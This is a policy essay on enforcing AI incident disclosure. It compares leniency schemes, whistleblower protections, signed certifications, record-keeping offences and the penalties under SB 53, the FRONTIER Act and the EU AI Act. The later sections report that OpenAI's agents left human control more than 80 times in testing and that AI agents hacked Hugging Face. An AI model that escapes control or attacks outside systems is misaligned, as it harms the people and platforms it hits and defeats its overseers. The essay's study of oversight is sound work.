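The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a bargain of this kind since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, which prevents the kind of profit in the $30,000 example.

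Studies of the policy have had mixed results. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and were often paperwork failures. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Companies that volunteer may differ from the rest, so this does not prove that leniency caused the improvement.

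AI developers would probably admit to sending letters late more readily than to suppressing logs. They would also have little to fear, and so little reason to confess, until someone had audited at least one of them.

Leniency may be more useful where a developer and a vendor have agreed that the vendor will refuse to share information, because each then holds evidence against the other, as cartel members do. After the United States began guaranteeing immunity to the first cartel member to come forward, in 1993, the rate at which the authorities discovered cartels rose by about 62%, according to Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). A reporting law could offer the same immunity to whichever company first produced the correspondence about their agreement.

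### People who know that nobody asked

An engineer at an evaluator may know both that a test went wrong and that the developer never requested the log, which makes her about the best witness a regulator could have. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where an insider can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. These figures exclude frauds that stayed hidden. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

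A hidden incident is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that large employers rarely manage to conspire with their staff to hide wages because any employee can expose the scheme. If each person who knows of an incident has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87% when 200 people know and 4% when four do. A frontier developer has thousands of staff, but only a handful of people at a small evaluator may have seen the log.

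SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers the developer's own employees who work on assessing or managing serious risks, but not the evaluator's engineer. California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a breach of a statute, but SB 53 does not require the developer to ask for her log, so there may be no breach to report. If the law required developers to obtain such information, it would also widen protection for people who report that a developer ignored that duty.

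European law is more helpful because the EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A labelling worker in Nairobi would still have trouble using the directive against her local employer.

Paying insiders a share of fines could also help, but current fines are too small. An insider who received 30% of a $1 million penalty would get $300,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. If fines were based on the developer's turnover, an insider's share could be enough to retire on.

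ARI's blueprint would let a whistleblower's report or an incident report trigger a special examination of the developer. This is a way to direct officials to the right vendor with little effort, provided they act before the vendor's next scheduled deletion.

### Signatures and missing files

The company pays any fine, but a manager decides whether to hide an adverse reply. In the example above, hiding it saves the company $400,000 after subtracting the expected fine, and little of that money goes to the manager. If she must sign a statement that the file is complete, and could go to prison for signing a false one, she has much more reason to include the reply.

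The US Congress applied this idea to company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify their financial reports, and face up to 10 years in prison for a certification they know to be false and up to 20 if they act wilfully. It is uncertain how much the signatures achieve. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied a summer 2002 order requiring the heads of the largest listed companies to swear to their accounts. They found no difference in share price reaction between companies that certified on time and companies that did not. This suggests that investors learned little from the signatures, though it does not show whether companies reported more honestly.

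The wording of a certificate matters at least as much as the penalty. A manager who has taken care to know nothing can safely sign "to my knowledge, this report is complete", but if she sent no letters, she cannot safely sign "I asked each vendor on the attached list for the records described there, and the file contains every reply". The FRONTIER Act would require the independent organisations that assess the largest developers to certify that their reports do not omit any material information. An assessor cannot honestly certify that about a vendor's log that neither it nor the developer has requested. The bill separately bans knowingly false statements in what developers publish when they release a model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

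A record-keeping offence avoids the need to prove what anyone knew. If the law requires a developer to keep each request and reply for five years, having no records is itself a breach. The regulator could also presume that the developer never sent a request it cannot produce. The penalty for a missing file must be at least as high as the penalty for the worst thing the file could contain. If the fine is $1 million for a gap in the log but $50,000 for losing the whole log, a developer with a gap would pay less by discarding the log.

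A handful of developers is no obstacle to any of this. The regulator would know the name of every person who signed.

### Powers in late 2026

None of the laws in force combines these tools. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the public cannot sue over ordinary breaches, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident. They include failing to question a vendor only if the developer has promised to do so in its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence while government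 bodies verify their claims. The report lists a stronger system of evaluation among the things California still needs.

The audits in Illinois will check whether a developer followed its framework and published what the law requires. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But if the framework does not mention requests to vendors, the auditor has no reason to check whether the developer made any.

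Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether a provider complies with the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each demand must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

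In current law, the fine for incomplete answers comes closest to penalizing omissions that cannot be seen, but its usefulness depends on what the Commission asks. A developer asked which incidents occurred in outside tests can truthfully answer that it knows of none. If the Commission instead asks for a list of every outside evaluator, the date the developer requested each one's incident logs, and the reply, any missing request or reply would show as a blank. The Commission can use this power only to question providers of AI models, not a cloud company or an evaluator that has no model of its own.

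The table shows how likely detection must be for each maximum penalty to outweigh the gain from not asking. The calculations count each failure to ask as one violation, though none of the laws clearly does so. The European row is for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Penalty | Maximum | Detection needed if silence saves $70,000 | Detection needed if silence saves $10 million |
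|---|---|---|---|
| **California's Unfair Competition Law** | $2,500 per violation | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| **California SB 53** | $1 million per violation | 7% | Cannot deter |
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | $1 million per day; $30 million after 30 days | 0.23% | 33% |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of turnover, or $600 million | 0.012% | 1.7% |

Maximum fines are rare, and a court would be unlikely to fine a company $600 million over one letter. Even 1% of the European maximum would be six times the most that SB 53 allows for a violation.

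### First uses of the powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. That omission was easy to spot because anyone can see when a public document is missing. The other set asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about attacks by their models. No fine seems to have followed yet.

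An outside group has already found a possible omission under SB 53 by comparing what a company promised to publish with what it published. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported the claim in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. This method works only for public promises, and few companies have promised anything about their vendors.

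The larger Californian case rests on older law. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls that a mistake in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Alabama had already issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws for all potentially relevant documents, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reports questions from a group of 15 states and an industry-wide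 inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an order to change the company's conduct, and the surrender of any profits from that conduct. The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The order and the loss of profits are a more serious threat than the penalties. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, though it could count differently.

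Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has not disclosed. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint calls OpenAI's replies to the subpoenas a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint also says the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident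 as severe, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

The state learned the figure of 80 only because OpenAI had looked and then disclosed it. A developer that had reviewed fewer transcripts could have reported fewer incidents and might have faced a weaker complaint. The same incentive not to look makes developers reluctant to question their vendors, and a lawsuit built on a company's own admissions may strengthen it.

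The lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which SB 53 does not provide. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Each side can also demand documents from companies outside the case, which could include OpenAI's evaluators and cloud suppliers. If the parties settle early, those companies may never be asked for their logs.
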